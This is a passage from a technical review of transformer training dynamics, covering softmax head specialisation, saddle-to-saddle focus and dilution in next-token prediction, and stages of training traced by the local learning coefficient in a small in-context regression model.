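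The model is a single layer of softmax attention with enough heads for all the tasks. Chen and colleagues proved that gradient flow on it has three phases:

- During the warm-up, the loss decreases slowly while each head gradually comes to favour one task.
- Around a threshold time, the loss drops suddenly. Each head settles on a single task and stops interfering with the others.
- The weights then converge to a point where one head provides most of the output for each task.

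Chen and colleagues illustrated this with three heads and three equally strong tasks, using 30-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt. The initial weights determined which head learned which task. They also proved that dividing the tasks among heads lowers the loss. When there are as many heads as tasks, the best possible single head has a loss equal to the trained model's loss multiplied by the number of heads.

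The proof requires keys and queries that start equal, a large input dimension and a long prompt. It also requires the initial weights to share their singular directions with the structure of the tasks. This alignment reduces the matrix equations to equations for the strength of each direction, much as in the model of Mainali and Teixeira. Training then only has to match heads to given tasks, whereas for a separate head in linear attention it must also find an eigenvector.

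Heads specialise in both the softmax and linear attention models, and small initial differences between heads affect the outcome. But rank-one heads in linear attention grow one after another, whereas the theorem of Chen and colleagues describes a single sudden drop in the loss, when all the heads settle on their tasks together. Their result is therefore evidence that softmax heads can specialise in stages, but not that they pass through a sequence of saddles.

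### Successive saddles in a next-token model

*Focus and Dilution* follows training from saddle to saddle, but on a different task. A one-layer transformer with one softmax head learns to predict the next token in random sequences. Each next token repeats the current one with a fixed probability and otherwise comes from a fixed distribution in which one token is frequent and the others are about equally rare. Training adjusts the keys, the queries, the embedding matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix that turns vectors into predictions. The theory uses gradient flow in the limit of unlimited data and very long sequences.

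It divides training from small weights into four stages:

1. The embedding and output matrices grow and become nearly rank one, in directions that the token frequencies determine. The keys and queries stay near zero.
2. Training reaches a saddle at which the model predicts the overall token frequencies, whatever the sequence. The keys and queries then grow exponentially, and attention focuses on the frequent token.
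3. The embeddings of the frequent token and the rare tokens move in opposite directions, which weakens the focus. The authors call this dilution.
4. A new embedding direction appears and allows the model to tell the rare tokens apart.

Attention grows late because the gradients of the keys and queries contain the embedding and output matrices as factors, so these gradients are tiny until those matrices have grown. The keys and queries then escape exponentially. In linear attention, a spare key-query pair likewise escapes exponentially once its head's value weight is large.

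The fourth stage depends on small differences in the data. If all the rare tokens are equally frequent, there is a critical point with no escape direction in the linear approximation. Changing two of their frequencies by a small amount δ creates an escape direction with a growth rate proportional to δ. The proof covers three tokens and needs a further condition.

Like the analysis of linear attention that assumes a form for the weights, this analysis explains individual steps better than the whole path. It assumes that training comes close to the second saddle, which simulations support, and it derives the dilution for weights that are exactly rank one. In a simulation with four tokens, the cycle of focus and dilution repeated for the less frequent tokens. The paper suggests that the model then faces a smaller version of the same problem, but does not prove this.

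The same simplified transformer, trained on Wikipedia text and on simple children's stories, also attended first to common tokens such as "the" and then spread its attention. These experiments did not test multiple layers, multiple heads or layer normalisation. They support the view that attention can learn by escaping successive saddles, but the equations differ from those for linear attention, and token frequencies, rather than the input covariance, set the directions.

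### Five stages in a full transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on in-context linear regression. The model had softmax attention, feedforward layers and layer normalisation, and it predicted every y in the sequence. The inputs and the hidden rules had variance one in every direction, and the outputs contained noise with variance 0.125.

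The researchers looked for stages by estimating the local learning coefficient rather than by examining the loss curve. This coefficient measures how tightly the loss confines the weights near a minimum. As h shrinks, the volume of nearby weights with a loss at most h above the minimum shrinks roughly as a power of h, and the coefficient is this power. For a single weight u with loss u², the allowed range is proportional to h^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. For the flatter loss u⁴, it is 1/4. A low coefficient means that the weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss, a property called degeneracy.

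Hoogland and colleagues estimated this coefficient throughout training and set the boundaries between stages where its curve levelled off. In the final version of the paper, published in 2025, they identified five stages.

| End of stage (steps) | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Its predictions shrank towards zero, the best answer without using the examples |
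| 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples in the prompt |
| 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | It became worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero |
| 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | The researchers found no significant change |

None of these stages corresponds to adding a principal component. The inputs have equal variance in every direction, so no component comes first, and the reported measurements do not track individual directions. The first stage ends close to the zero function, where linear attention with small weights begins. The second stage accounts for more than 80 per cent of the total fall in loss and is the closest counterpart to the single drop of merged attention. But it lasts 39,000 steps, and the similarity does not show that a saddle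 caused the fall.

The third and fourth stages do not fit the theory of deep linear networks, in which training passes through solutions of increasing complexity. In these stages the local learning coefficient, another measure of complexity, fell while the loss continued to improve. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the vanishing normalisation weights explain part of the fall, because the output then no longer depends on many other weights. They say a full explanation is an open problem.

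Other random seeds gave similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues present the results as a case study and do not claim that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in behaviour. The experiment shows that stages occur, but not that they arise from saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A more direct test would be to train the same transformer on inputs with unequal variances and compare its predictions during training with principal component regression.
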